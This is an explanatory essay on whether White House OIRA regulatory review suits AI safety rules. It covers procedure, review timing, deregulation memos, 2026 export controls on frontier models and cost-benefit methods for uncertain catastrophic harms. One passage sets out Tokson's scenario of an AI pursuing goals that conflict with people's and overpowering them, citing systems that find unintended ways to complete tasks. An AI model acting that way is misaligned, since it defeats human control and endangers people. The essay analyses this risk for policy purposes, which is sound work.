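# Does White House regulatory review suit fast-moving AI?

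## How OIRA review works and why people defend or oppose it

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) is part of the White House budget office. Its staff read important draft rules from federal agencies before publication, send them to other agencies for comment, and check whether the expected benefits justify the costs. Congress created the office in 1980. President Reagan put it in charge of reviewing rules in 1981, and President Clinton's 1993 Executive Order 12866 still governs the review. Every president since has kept the arrangement, though several have changed its details.

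Earlier disputes over central review mostly concerned areas such as pollution and workplace safety. AI is a harder subject in some ways, because a model's abilities can change within months, many agencies have some authority over its uses, and some of the harms that worry safety researchers have no track record from which to estimate a probability. As of June 2025, Congress had passed no law granting broad authority over the development or use of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An agency that wanted to issue an AI safety rule would therefore have to base it on an existing statute written for narrower or older purposes, and would very probably have to send it to OIRA.

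### An imagined AI safety rule, from draft to court

Suppose the Commerce Department wants developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to test each new model for its ability to assist cyberattacks and report the results before release. This hypothetical rule and its numbers illustrate the real steps of OIRA review. Most of the steps come from *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025), in which OIRA's then acting head explained the process to agencies new to it.

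The department first tells OIRA what it plans and whether it thinks the rule is "significant", which determines whether OIRA reviews it. A desk officer, OIRA's staff contact for the department, replies within ten business days with a decision or questions. A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, materially harm a sector or public safety, clash with another agency's action, alter federal benefit or grant programs, or raise novel legal or policy issues. The testing rule would probably qualify on novelty alone, even if it cost little. Clark also includes in the novelty test the "major questions doctrine", under which the Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. Relabeling the rule as guidance would not avoid this process, because agency guidance documents also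 count as regulatory actions.

The department then prepares a cost-benefit analysis, which compares what the rule is likely to gain and lose, in money where possible. For a safety rule, harm avoided is a benefit, while testing bills, delayed products and lost innovation are costs. Suppose testing costs developers $150 million a year, and the department's economists think it would cut the yearly chance of a $20 billion cyber disaster from 3 percent to 2 percent. That reduction is worth 1 percent of $20 billion, or $200 million a year, so the rule has a net benefit of $50 million a year. But nobody has measured how much testing would reduce the chance, and if the cut is only half a percentage point, the benefit falls to $100 million and the rule has a net cost of $50 million a year.

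Circular A-4, the budget office's instructions for this kind of analysis, applies in full once a rule's yearly effects may exceed $100 million. The edition in force is from 2003, which the budget office reinstated in February 2025 in place of a 2023 revision. Analysts must compare the rule with a baseline, the world as it would be without the rule. This is probably difficult for AI, because developers may already run the tests a rule would require, or may start next year, in which case the rule adds little cost and little benefit. Analysts must also assess alternatives, such as testing only the largest models, and describe in words any effects they cannot express in money. They must convert future costs and benefits to present value at both 3 and 7 percent a year. A $1 billion loss avoided ten years from now is worth about $744 million today at 3 percent and $508 million at 7. When a rule's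 effects exceed $1 billion, analysts must also include a formal numerical analysis of uncertainty.

The department would also have to find ten rules to repeal, unless the testing rule received an exemption. Executive Order 14192, which President Trump issued in 2025, requires agencies to eliminate ten existing regulations for each new one, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026).

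Once the department submits the complete draft, the desk officer passes it to interested agencies, White House policy councils and legal offices. For the testing rule, these might include the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. OIRA relays all their comments to the department, which responds and revises the draft, often over several rounds. If staff cannot settle a disagreement, it goes to more senior officials and, if necessary, to the president, according to *Managing Regulatory Review in the Biden Administration*, a 2024 lecture by Revesz, who headed OIRA at the time. Outsiders, including AI companies and safety groups, can ask for a meeting to make their case. Officials will listen and ask questions without revealing where the draft stands.

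OIRA has up to 90 calendar days to complete its review, or 45 if it has already reviewed the same material and the facts have not changed. Executive Order 12866 lets the budget director extend the period once, by up to 30 days. The agency head can also request an extension, and the order sets no limit on such extensions. Clark notes that many reviews finish well before day 90 and some run past it. Deregulatory actions, which repeal or loosen requirements, now have faster deadlines.

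The department cannot publish the rule until OIRA concludes its review, which gives the office its power. OIRA can clear the draft with or without changes. It can also return the draft with a letter if the analysis is poor or does not support the standards chosen, or if the rule conflicts with the president's priorities. Clark calls such letters a last resort. A department that sees no way to satisfy the reviewers can withdraw the draft, so OIRA can stop a rule without formally rejecting it.

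Clearance at this point covers only a proposal. The department publishes it, takes public comments, answers them and revises the rule, a procedure called notice and comment. The final version goes back to OIRA for a second review before publication.

After that, Congress can overturn the rule with a resolution under the Congressional Review Act, and the department may not reissue it in substantially the same form unless a new law authorizes it. Presidents have signed 42 such resolutions since 1996, 22 of them between January 2025 and early February 2026, according to *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (Graham and Noe, 2026). Graham ran OIRA under George W. Bush, and Noe was a counselor there.

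Companies can also sue. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and Graham and Noe argue that courts increasingly expect agencies to show that a rule does more good than harm. One of their examples is a federal court in Texas that set aside the Federal Trade Commission's ban on noncompete clauses because the agency lacked authority and its evidence was flawed. An AI rule based on an old statute would presumably face challenges on the same two grounds, and the department's analysis for OIRA would become part of its defense in court.

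### What OIRA does not review

OIRA reviews general rules. It does not review statutes or most orders aimed at a single firm, such as an enforcement decision against one AI developer. An agency that decides not to act on a risk has nothing to submit, and OIRA may send it a "prompt letter" suggesting action but cannot compel any. Rules on military and foreign affairs are also exempt, unless they concern imports or exports of non-defense goods. Read literally, that exception means a general rule restricting exports of commercial AI chips would still go to OIRA.

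Some federal oversight of AI is not issued as a published rule. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A company or safety group that dislikes such a framework has no published proposal to comment on.

### Executive Order 14215 and the independent agencies

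Until 2025, Executive Order 12866 exempted the independent regulatory agencies from central review. Most of these are commissions that Congress had partly insulated from presidential control, such as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). President Trump ended most of this exemption with Executive Order 14215, published in the Federal Register (2025) on February 24. It amends the 1993 order's definition of "agency" so that the commissions must now submit their rules for review, as other agencies do. Clark gave them until April 21 to comply. The Federal Reserve keeps its exemption for monetary policy but not for its regulation of banks.

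The change raised a procedural problem, because federal law requires multi-member commissions to deliberate in public, but OIRA's exchanges are confidential. Relying on a 2019 Justice Department opinion, Clark argues that talks between OIRA and a commission's staff are not a "meeting" in the legal sense. The commissioners can then adopt any changes from the review in a single vote at the end.

Judging by the agencies it covers, the order could matter a good deal for AI. An FCC rule on AI-generated phone calls, an FTC rule on deceptive chatbots and an SEC rule on automated trading advice would once have bypassed OIRA. Now OIRA can compare them before publication, and the president's staff can object to any of them.

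### The 2020 memorandum on AI rules

Agencies have had instructions specific to AI outside government since November 2020, when the budget director, Vought (2020), issued *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, usually called M-21-06. Agencies are to avoid needlessly hampering innovation or taking a precautionary approach that holds AI to an impossibly high standard. They should compare an AI system's risks with those of whatever it would replace; if it lowers the risk, the rules should presumably permit it. The memorandum then lists ten principles, on matters such as public participation, fairness, disclosure and safety. Vought favored performance standards over technical specifications because he expected AI to change too quickly for rigid designs, and he asked agencies to consider pilot programs or voluntary standards before writing rules. OIRA was to coordinate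 the agencies through its ordinary review.

This leaves room for safety rules. Agencies may regulate specific, identifiable risks on good evidence, and the degree of risk should determine how strict the rules are. In an appendix, Vought acknowledged that an AI system may pursue its goals in ways that diverge from what people intended. Still, the department in the imagined case would have to explain why voluntary testing is not enough and count lost innovation as a cost.

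M-21-06 appears to still be in force. In a footnote to *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) told agencies to consult it when dealing with AI outside government. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, also drew on it for *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of requirements current in July 2025. None of the memoranda that OMB, the budget office, issued from January 2025 to June 24, 2026 has a title suggesting that it replaces M-21-06.

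Under M-21-06, agencies with authority over AI were supposed to file plans by May 2021, but the departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security and the Interior were still working on theirs in 2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the White House science office had never told agencies which of them had to follow the memorandum. The office disagreed with GAO's recommendation to do so. In the memorandum, Vought wrote about "narrow" AI, meaning systems for specialized tasks, whereas frontier models are general-purpose. It is therefore debatable how much weight M-21-06 would carry for the testing rule.

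### The case for review

Revesz argues that OIRA review is a form of management that saves time overall, because the office spots disputes early, settles them in an orderly way and keeps agencies from working at cross-purposes. He rejects the idea that OIRA exists to delay or weaken rules. The president's staff had seven policy offices in 1981 and fifteen by 2024, and somebody has to turn their opinions into one position. He also values the outside information that the process gathers through research and public participation, and he thinks a second look at a rule's legal basis helps the rule survive hostile courts.

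He made this case for regulation in general, and listed AI among several Biden initiatives that had required agencies to work together. His argument can be extended to AI rules, where it is strongest when agencies' responsibilities overlap. The same model may answer medical questions, screen job applicants and write code for a power company, and health, employment and energy regulators could each demand a different test of it. An office that sees all three drafts can at least notice the overlap. The argument about outside knowledge also applies, since many of the people who understand frontier models work outside government, but a good number of them work for the companies that a safety rule would bind.

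Graham and Noe agree with much of this and name AI as an issue that will keep requiring agencies to collaborate. They admit that their years at OIRA may bias them. In their view, agencies devoted to one mission can develop tunnel vision, and OIRA's wider perspective corrects it cheaply. If review makes a single $1 billion rule 10 percent better, the $100 million gain is more than ten times the office's annual budget, which is under $10 million. That calculation leaves out what the public loses when review delays a good rule or makes a rule worse.

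Graham and Noe disagree with Revesz about how much analysis to require. President Biden raised the threshold for a full cost-benefit analysis from $100 million to $200 million, and President Trump has since restored the old figure. Revesz defended the increase as a way to save effort for the rules that matter most. Graham and Noe suspect that agencies already analyze too little, citing a survey of 106 major rules from 2010 to 2013 in which only two fully quantified costs and benefits. They think a higher threshold could return after proper study, and they expect online meetings with OIRA, which became routine under Biden, to last.

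Graham and Noe do not expect the return of a Biden change that would matter more for AI. It let only the head of OIRA, not desk officers, call in a rule for review merely because it was novel. If they are right, OIRA's staff will still be able to call in a low-cost AI rule because it raises new questions. Graham and Noe also want OIRA to press agencies harder on whether a market failure exists before they regulate, and cite AI as a field where a mistaken rule could do great harm to useful innovation.

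### The case against review

The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, criticizes OIRA as powerful but obscure. It calls cost-benefit analysis a biased tool that the office has used since the Reagan years to weaken or kill rules. The group argues that review happens with little public oversight and under rules that favor corporate interests. It wants agency experts back at the center of decisions, and analysis that takes proper account of equity. It also objects that the ten-for-one order makes the budget director a gatekeeper for an agency's entire agenda, whereas review had dealt with one rule at a time.

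The critics have a point about secrecy, and Clark's own description supports them. OIRA keeps a public log of the drafts under review and lists its meetings with outsiders, but comments from other agencies stay confidential. People can request the draft the agency first submitted only after the rule is public. If Commerce withdrew the testing rule under pressure, outsiders might never learn which office had objected or why.

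Whether review favors industry is harder to settle. Companies and safety groups have the same right to a meeting, but Graham and Noe point out that before online meetings became routine, using it generally meant traveling to Washington or hiring a lawyer there. Large firms could afford that more easily. Revesz replies that good analysis also exposes rules that are too weak. By inference, AI developers hold much of the evidence on both costs and dangers, because they know what a test costs them and know more than any agency about what their models can do. Reviewers who rely on developers' figures may therefore hear more about the costs than about the dangers.

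The group's demand for agency expertise is also relevant to AI, though this is again an inference. OIRA has had between forty and sixty staff since 1990, and they now also review the independent agencies' rules. They cannot all be specialists in machine learning. Desk officers may draw on technology experts elsewhere in the president's office, but reviewers without that help could misjudge a technical requirement or spend weeks learning what it means. Deferring to the agency solves the problem only if the agency has people who understand frontier models, and an agency working from an old statute may have hired people for different work.

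## Does review make AI rules too slow?

Legal scholars were complaining about slow federal rulemaking decades before modern AI. They argue that courts, Congress and the White House have added so many procedural demands that agencies need years to issue a rule, or avoid trying, a problem they call "ossification." If they are right, an AI safety rule could be out of date before it takes effect. But most of the available figures suggest that OIRA causes a fairly small share of the delay.

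### The ossification argument and its test

In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, the classic statement of the problem, McGarity (1992) argued that notice and comment had started out simple and become rigid and burdensome. He blamed the courts most. Under the "hard look" doctrine, which federal judges developed in the early 1970s, a court may throw out a rule unless the agency explains its decision in detail, considers alternatives and justifies any departure from past practice. Agencies therefore compile huge records and write long defenses before anyone has sued. Analysis requirements and White House review add to the work. McGarity expected agencies to regulate less, take longer, abandon more proposals and turn to less suitable methods. In the 1960s, the Federal Trade Commission took one to two years to turn a proposal into a final rule. McGarity thought an average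 rule might take five years by 1992.

In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) looked for these effects at the Interior Department, whose main agencies existed throughout the study period, 1950 to 1990, and regulated subjects as varied as grazing and endangered species. They matched the department's 2,792 notice-and-comment proposals from those years with final rules, then compared the years up to 1975 with the years after, when ossification had supposedly set in.

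The Interior Department's average yearly number of proposals and final rules rose by more than half, and it completed about 88 percent of its proposals in the later period, against 89 percent before 1976. But the share of rules it finalized within a year of proposing them fell from about 90 percent to 65 percent, and reaching 90 percent now took about two years. Yackee and Yackee consider this tolerable, since fewer than 1 percent of the rules took five years or more. They also think the public benefited from the extra time. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency had begun to answer comments properly.

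The rise in volume is weaker evidence than it looks. Congress gave Interior new work during these years, notably under the Endangered Species Act of 1973. Also, nobody can count the rules that officials never proposed because they expected opposition, and Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they could not test for this.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that they had studied the wrong rules. He argued that routine rulemaking works well enough, and that ossification affects the hundred or so rules a year with large economic stakes. He also objected that they measured time only from the proposal, after agencies had done much of the work. He cited a study by Wagner, Barnes and Peters of 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules, in which the agency spent an average of four years preparing a proposal and another year and a half finalizing it. Pierce admits that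 he had long believed in ossification, and that most studies of high-stakes rules cover only one or a few cases.

Neither side was writing about AI, but a rule on testing frontier models would probably resemble Pierce's high-stakes rules more than a typical Interior rule. It would be technically difficult and contested, and the companies it bound could afford to sue. Interior's averages are therefore probably too optimistic for such a rule.

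### How much of the delay is OIRA's?

An economically significant rule takes about two and a half years from its first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda, and almost four at the EPA, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, compared those figures with OIRA's review times in five sample years. Formal review accounted for 3 to 9 percent of the total time, and 5.8 percent on average.

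That average is about 53 days, roughly the length of one review at the time. OIRA normally reviews a significant rule twice, so the true share may be about double. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews 2026), an annual survey from a free-market group, puts the typical review at roughly two and a half months. Two reviews of that length would take five months, or a sixth of a thirty-month rulemaking.

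Reviews have been much slower in some periods. The Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholars ACUS Recommendations to OIRA Fall Short* cites figures from the Administrative Conference, a federal body that studies procedure. The average review lengthened from 51 days to 79 in 2012 and then to 140 in the first half of 2013. Seventeen agencies had average reviews of more than 90 days in early 2013, compared with two in 2011.

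The official figures may also understate the delay. Agency employees told Copeland, who wrote the conference's study, that OIRA sometimes reviewed drafts informally before it would count them as submitted, according to The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* (2013). These informal reviews could be long, and they didn't count toward the 90 days. Agencies may also spend months on analysis because they expect OIRA to demand it. Legal Planet found no data on either effect, so the formal share is best read as a minimum.

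Studies that compare rules with and without White House review give some reason to doubt that the hidden delay is enormous. Kerwin and Furlong examined 150 EPA rules in 1992 and found barely any association between review and the time a rule took, according to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012). Yackee and Yackee studied rules from 1983 to 2006 and found that review did not significantly lengthen the time from proposal to final rule. Their result does not rule out delay before the proposal, when an agency would do most of its defensive preparation.

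Other parts of the process take longer than review. Notice and comment usually lasts at least a year, according to Government Executive's *Experts say Trump inflated his deregulation numbers* (2026). Drafting and analysis may take several more years, as they did at the EPA, though no one has worked out how that time divides among the science, cost-benefit analysis and preparing for lawsuits. Pierce attributes most of that time to the courts. Judges may strike down a final rule that the proposal did not foreshadow, so agencies try to nearly finish a rule before proposing it.

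Litigation can continue for years after publication, but it rarely ends a policy entirely. Jordan followed 61 rules that the federal appeals court in Washington sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995, and found that the agency recovered at least part of what it had wanted in all but five cases.

AI companies work to a much shorter schedule. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. By July 2026 it had reached GPT-5.6, whose rollout it had delayed, reportedly at the White House's request (Londoño, 2026, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*). One OIRA review can therefore last as long as the gap between two models. But if an agency had put a rule on its agenda when GPT-5 came out and taken the usual two and a half years, it would finish in early 2028. Without either OIRA review, it would still finish only in about September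 2027, more than a year after OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of ways to restrict dangerous AI, raises concerns about the same mismatch and attributes it to administrative procedure generally. How much the mismatch matters depends on what the rule requires. A duty to test every new model for cyberattack skills could stay useful through many releases, while a rule that names a particular test might be useless after one or two.

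### Faster review for repeals

In October 2025 the Trump administration took up the ossification complaint when Clark, then OIRA's acting head, quoted Pierce's article in memorandum M-25-36 and complained that excessive procedure discourages agencies from acting. His remedy covers only deregulatory actions. OIRA now aims to finish reviewing a repeal within 28 days if it rests on a factual record, and within 14 days if the agency considers the existing rule "facially unlawful", meaning plainly contrary to a statute, the Constitution or Supreme Court precedent. Clark allowed for longer reviews when a repeal is technically complex, deregulates a whole sector or is likely to be challenged in court. For a new safety rule, OIRA still has the ordinary 90 days and possible extensions.

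The memorandum's other shortcuts could save more time. Agencies may presume that repeals do not require the usual separate consultations with states and tribes. When they repeal a facially unlawful rule, Clark wants them to skip notice and comment under the "good cause" exception, which applies if comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. He reasons that no comment could make an unlawful rule lawful. Skipping a year of notice and comment saves far more time than cutting a review from 90 days to 14. *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, points out that the memorandum lacks the force of law. A court could therefore still decide that an agency had misused the exception.

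AI rules may be especially exposed to this treatment. Clark lists rules that fail the major questions doctrine among his examples of facially unlawful rules. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to a scheme for approving AI models, so they think Congress would have to pass a new law first. If one administration spent years issuing an AI safety rule under an old statute, the next could try to repeal it in weeks.

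OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*, the final account for fiscal year 2025, lists 646 deregulatory actions and 5 regulatory ones, a ratio of 129 to 1. OIRA counted a new rule as regulatory only if it was significant and imposed costs, but counted any final action that reduced costs as deregulatory. Only 218 of the 646 changed the Code of Federal Regulations, where binding rules are collected. Counting only those lowers the ratio to 43 to 1. OIRA "gamed its methodology", according to a GW Regulatory Studies Center analysis reported by Government Executive. A budget office spokesperson answered that deregulation was a victory whether or not it appeared in the Federal Register. The Commerce Department, which would issue the imagined testing rule, recorded nine deregulatory actions and no regulatory ones.

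These totals do not measure speed. The new deadlines cannot explain them, because the fiscal year ended three weeks before Clark issued M-25-36. The shortage of new rules is more plausibly due to the ten-for-one requirement and the administration's general dislike of regulation.

Three specialists responded to Clark in a Regulatory Review series introduced by *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process*. Farber, a Berkeley law professor, concluded in "The Case Against Rollback Exceptionalism" that Clark's case for deregulation does not succeed. Shapiro, of Rutgers, saw another blow to cost-benefit analysis that would give executive review unequal power. Dudley, a former head of OIRA, thought the memorandum could change regulation faster than ever. She also worried about losing analytical rigor, coordination between agencies and accountability, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, which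 she directs.

They were responding to a memorandum about repeals in general, so the implications for AI are an inference. Clark's best argument is that an agency adopts a rule based on predictions and can later compare them with what happened. This argument has some force for AI. Regulators may learn nothing about the next generation of models from a test designed for an earlier one, and an agency might be more willing to try a rule if it could easily undo it.

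But repealing a rule also involves predicting what developers will do once the requirement is gone. The imagined testing rule would gain or lose $50 million a year, depending on how well testing worked, so the 62 days between a 28-day review and a 90-day one are worth about $8.5 million. If the rule is good, the longer review loses that amount by delaying its adoption but saves it by delaying a later administration's repeal. If the rule is bad, the effects are reversed. OIRA therefore can't tell which deadline is better just from knowing that an action is a repeal.

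It would be better to set deadlines according to how strong the evidence is and how hard a mistake would be to undo. Fourteen days may be plenty for deleting a test that no longer works on current models, but it looks too short for removing a safeguard against serious cyberattacks, where an error could do damage that no later rule would repair.

### The AI chip export rule

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion is a recent AI rule that went through part of this process. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published it on January 15, 2025, restricting exports of advanced AI chips and the weights of some powerful models. As an interim final rule, it could take legal effect before the agency answered public comments. The Trump administration disliked it, and in May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it in the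 meantime.

The formal replacement took much longer. It reached OIRA on February 26, 2026, under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows OIRA's notices. The government had promised in its regulatory agenda to rescind parts of the framework and issue something more streamlined. On March 13 OIRA announced that Commerce had withdrawn the draft, according to the blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The blogger did not know why and expected a revised version to follow.

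According to the blog's dates, 407 days passed between the interim rule and the replacement's arrival at OIRA, and formal review took another 15. OIRA therefore had the draft for less than 4 percent of the total time, and for less than the 28 days Clark allows for an ordinary repeal. Someone looking only at the review period would conclude that OIRA hardly delayed the rule.

That may be wrong, because the dates do not show who wanted the withdrawal. OIRA or another agency may have raised an objection that Commerce could not answer in time. Commerce may have changed its mind, or the White House may have decided on a different export policy. The dates also do not show whether OIRA had discussed the draft informally during the previous year, or how much of that year was spent on policy disputes that would have happened under any procedure. *In Search of Slowness* similarly argues that, in older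 case studies, White House review can look like the cause of a delay that came from uncertainty about policy or disagreement within the agency.

### Faster and less open tools

McGarity also warned that agencies would escape slow procedures by using "less participatory" methods. The general evidence for this is thin. According to Yackee and Yackee, Raso found an average of only 0.08 significant guidance documents per formal rule at five agencies from 1996 to 2006. If agencies were avoiding rulemaking on a large scale, they were mostly not using published guidance to do it.

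The government's treatment of frontier AI in 2026 fits the warning better. In June President Trump issued an executive order that set out a voluntary process for evaluating the most capable models and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls against the company's two most advanced models, and the models were unavailable until July 1, according to the legal publication Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The controls barred foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic found the ban so difficult to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone.

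No ordinary rulemaking could have moved that quickly. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that the public lost transparency as a result. The government gave its reasons verbally and released no expert evaluation, Anthropic had to negotiate in private to have the controls lifted, and other developers still had no public standard for what makes a model too dangerous. He dislikes formal approval systems such as the one for new drugs, but thinks this arrangement may be worse, because drug regulators must at least give technical reasons and follow a known process. The testing framework has the same defect because it is unpublished, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information.

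Slow rulemaking did not necessarily cause any of this. The administration may have preferred discretion, which lets officials treat each company and model as they see fit and change course without explaining themselves. Londoño's criticism suggests this too, since he complains about unchecked executive power rather than slow procedure. The president also controls OIRA. Clark promised 14-day reviews for repeals, so the White House could presumably have hurried an AI safety rule through if it had wanted one. Weak legal authority is another possible reason for avoiding a rule. Courts may demand a clear statute, which faster review would not supply.

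The 2025 chip rule was an interim final rule, which lets an agency act first and take comments afterwards. Clark recommended such rules in M-25-36. An administration worried mainly about delay could have tried one for frontier models, if it could find a statute to support it. Even an interim rule would probably have taken longer than three days, so the need for speed could reasonably explain the emergency action against Anthropic. But it is a poor explanation for the secrecy of the testing framework, which the White House could publish immediately without any rulemaking.

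## Can cost-benefit analysis count uncertain AI harms?

Whether the imagined testing rule passed or failed depended on one unmeasured number, how much testing reduces the chance of a cyber disaster. For larger AI harms, the chance of the disaster itself may also be unknown. Cost-benefit analysis normally multiplies the size of a harm by its probability, so an agency without a probability has to reason in some other way or leave the harm out of its totals.

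### Risk, bounded uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty

The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes both wrote about this problem in 1921, and Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, applies their ideas to regulation. Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran OIRA under President Obama, uses "risk" for cases where people can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Under Knightian uncertainty, they can list the outcomes but cannot give probabilities. Under "bounded" uncertainty, they know only that a probability lies within a range, such as 10 to 20 percent. A range of 1 to 99 percent is close to pure Knightian uncertainty.

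Sunstein uses AI as one of his examples. He asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and doubts that anyone has grounds for choosing one of these figures. He does not discuss how OIRA should review AI rules.

Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have denied that this kind of uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs may still face real uncertainty. An observer could likewise infer a probability of disaster from an agency's decision not to regulate AI, but that number would not be evidence of how dangerous AI is.

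Sunstein accepts that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation and that most problems involve, at worst, bounded uncertainty. Tokson (2024), a law professor, argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that AI risk can be roughly estimated too. He was responding to the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, who argued that history can't guide estimates of human extinction by AI because nothing similar enough has happened. Tokson divides the scenario into three steps: developers build an extremely capable AI, it pursues goals that conflict with people's, and people lose out to it. Each step has partial precedents, such as programs that already beat people at chess, systems that found unintended ways to complete a task, and species that died out after a more capable one arrived. Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives an estimate for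 the whole scenario.

This limits the guesswork, but the limits may be very loose. If each step could have a probability from 10 to 90 percent, the product could be anything from 0.1 to 73 percent. Surveys of experts do not settle the matter either. Tokson cites one in which most respondents put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers with a median answer of 5 percent, and acknowledge that small changes in wording shifted the answers to an earlier survey.

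### Break-even analysis

When an agency knows the range of possible outcomes, it can sometimes decide without knowing their probabilities. Sunstein imagines a cybersecurity regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall, but even the lowest figure exceeds the cost, so the agency should go ahead. He also imagines a technology, possibly a use of AI, that does $500 million of harm but brings at least $600 million in benefits, so banning it would be a mistake.

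Break-even analysis gives no answer when the range of possible values extends to both sides of the break-even point. In one of Sunstein's cases, for example, a technology's costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion, with no probabilities for any outcome.

Suppose an AI rule costs $500 million a year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly probability of the disaster by 1 in 2,000 ($500 million divided by $1 trillion). If experts' estimates of the cut range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the yearly benefit could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 billion, and the analysis can't show whether the rule is worth its cost.

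Treating every possibility as equally likely does not help much, and Sunstein calls it arbitrary. For the invented rule, the result depends on how an analyst averages the two estimates. The simple average is about 1 in 200, which makes the rule worth $5 billion a year. The midpoint in orders of magnitude is about 1 in 3,200, which makes the rule worth only $316 million a year, so an analyst who used it would reject the rule.

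The break-even figure can still narrow the argument. A rule cannot remove more risk than exists, so anyone who puts the yearly chance of disaster below 1 in 2,000 must reject this one. Someone who puts it at 1 in 200 need only decide whether the rule would remove at least a tenth of that risk. Engineers may be able to help answer that question even if they cannot agree on how likely a disaster is.

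### Maximin

Maximin is a rule for choosing without probabilities, by picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein discusses, illustrates it with two gambles. One either pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other either pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second looks much wiser.

John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it made sense only in special circumstances. He named three conditions:

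- The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or can do so only very uncertainly.
- The chooser cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise any imaginable horror would justify precautions.

AI may meet the first and third conditions, but the second is doubtful. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He illustrates this with a technology that could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Maximin would require banning it, even though a country could easily absorb the loss. A society that spent whatever it took to remove every unquantifiable threat might have nothing left for dangers it knows are likely.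 Precautions can also create uncertain risks of their own.

He is less impressed by economists' objection to Rawls that maximin makes sense only for someone infinitely averse to risk. The objection assumes the chooser has probabilities to work with, and under Knightian uncertainty there are none. He thinks it has some force, though, when uncertainty is bounded and every probability in the range is tiny.

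Tokson calls AI a prime example of a technology to which maximin should apply, and concludes that meaningful regulation is better than waiting. But taken literally, maximin doesn't support the invented rule. Disaster remains possible with the rule in place, so its worst outcome is a $1 trillion loss plus $500 million in compliance costs, slightly worse than the loss alone. Maximin favors measures that eliminate the worst case. For AI, that might mean something close to a ban, which would sacrifice the most benefits. Tokson's case for modest safety rules is better understood as an argument for paying extra to reduce a grave danger, as people do when they buy insurance.

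Sunstein similarly suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what is lost by guarding against it. Officials can often give rough answers to both questions without probabilities. This suggests that a duty to test models is easier to justify than a ban on training them, because much less is lost if the fear proves groundless. Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, for AI among other things, when a catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more is imprudent, and he accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions.

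### Weighing the best and worst cases

*Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) recommends that agencies use several tools more exact than maximin. Farber, the Berkeley law professor who criticized Clark's memorandum on repeals, takes his main examples from climate change, but he names runaway AI as another catastrophe with no precedent from which to estimate a probability.

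One of his tools, α-maxmin, takes a weighted average of the best and worst plausible results. The weight on the worst, α, expresses how pessimistic the decision maker is. Compared with having no rule, the invented AI rule has a net benefit of $9.5 billion a year on the most favorable estimate and a net cost of $490 million a year on the least favorable. An official who put 90 percent of the weight on the worst result would still value the rule at $509 million a year, and would reject it only if that weight exceeded about 95 percent.

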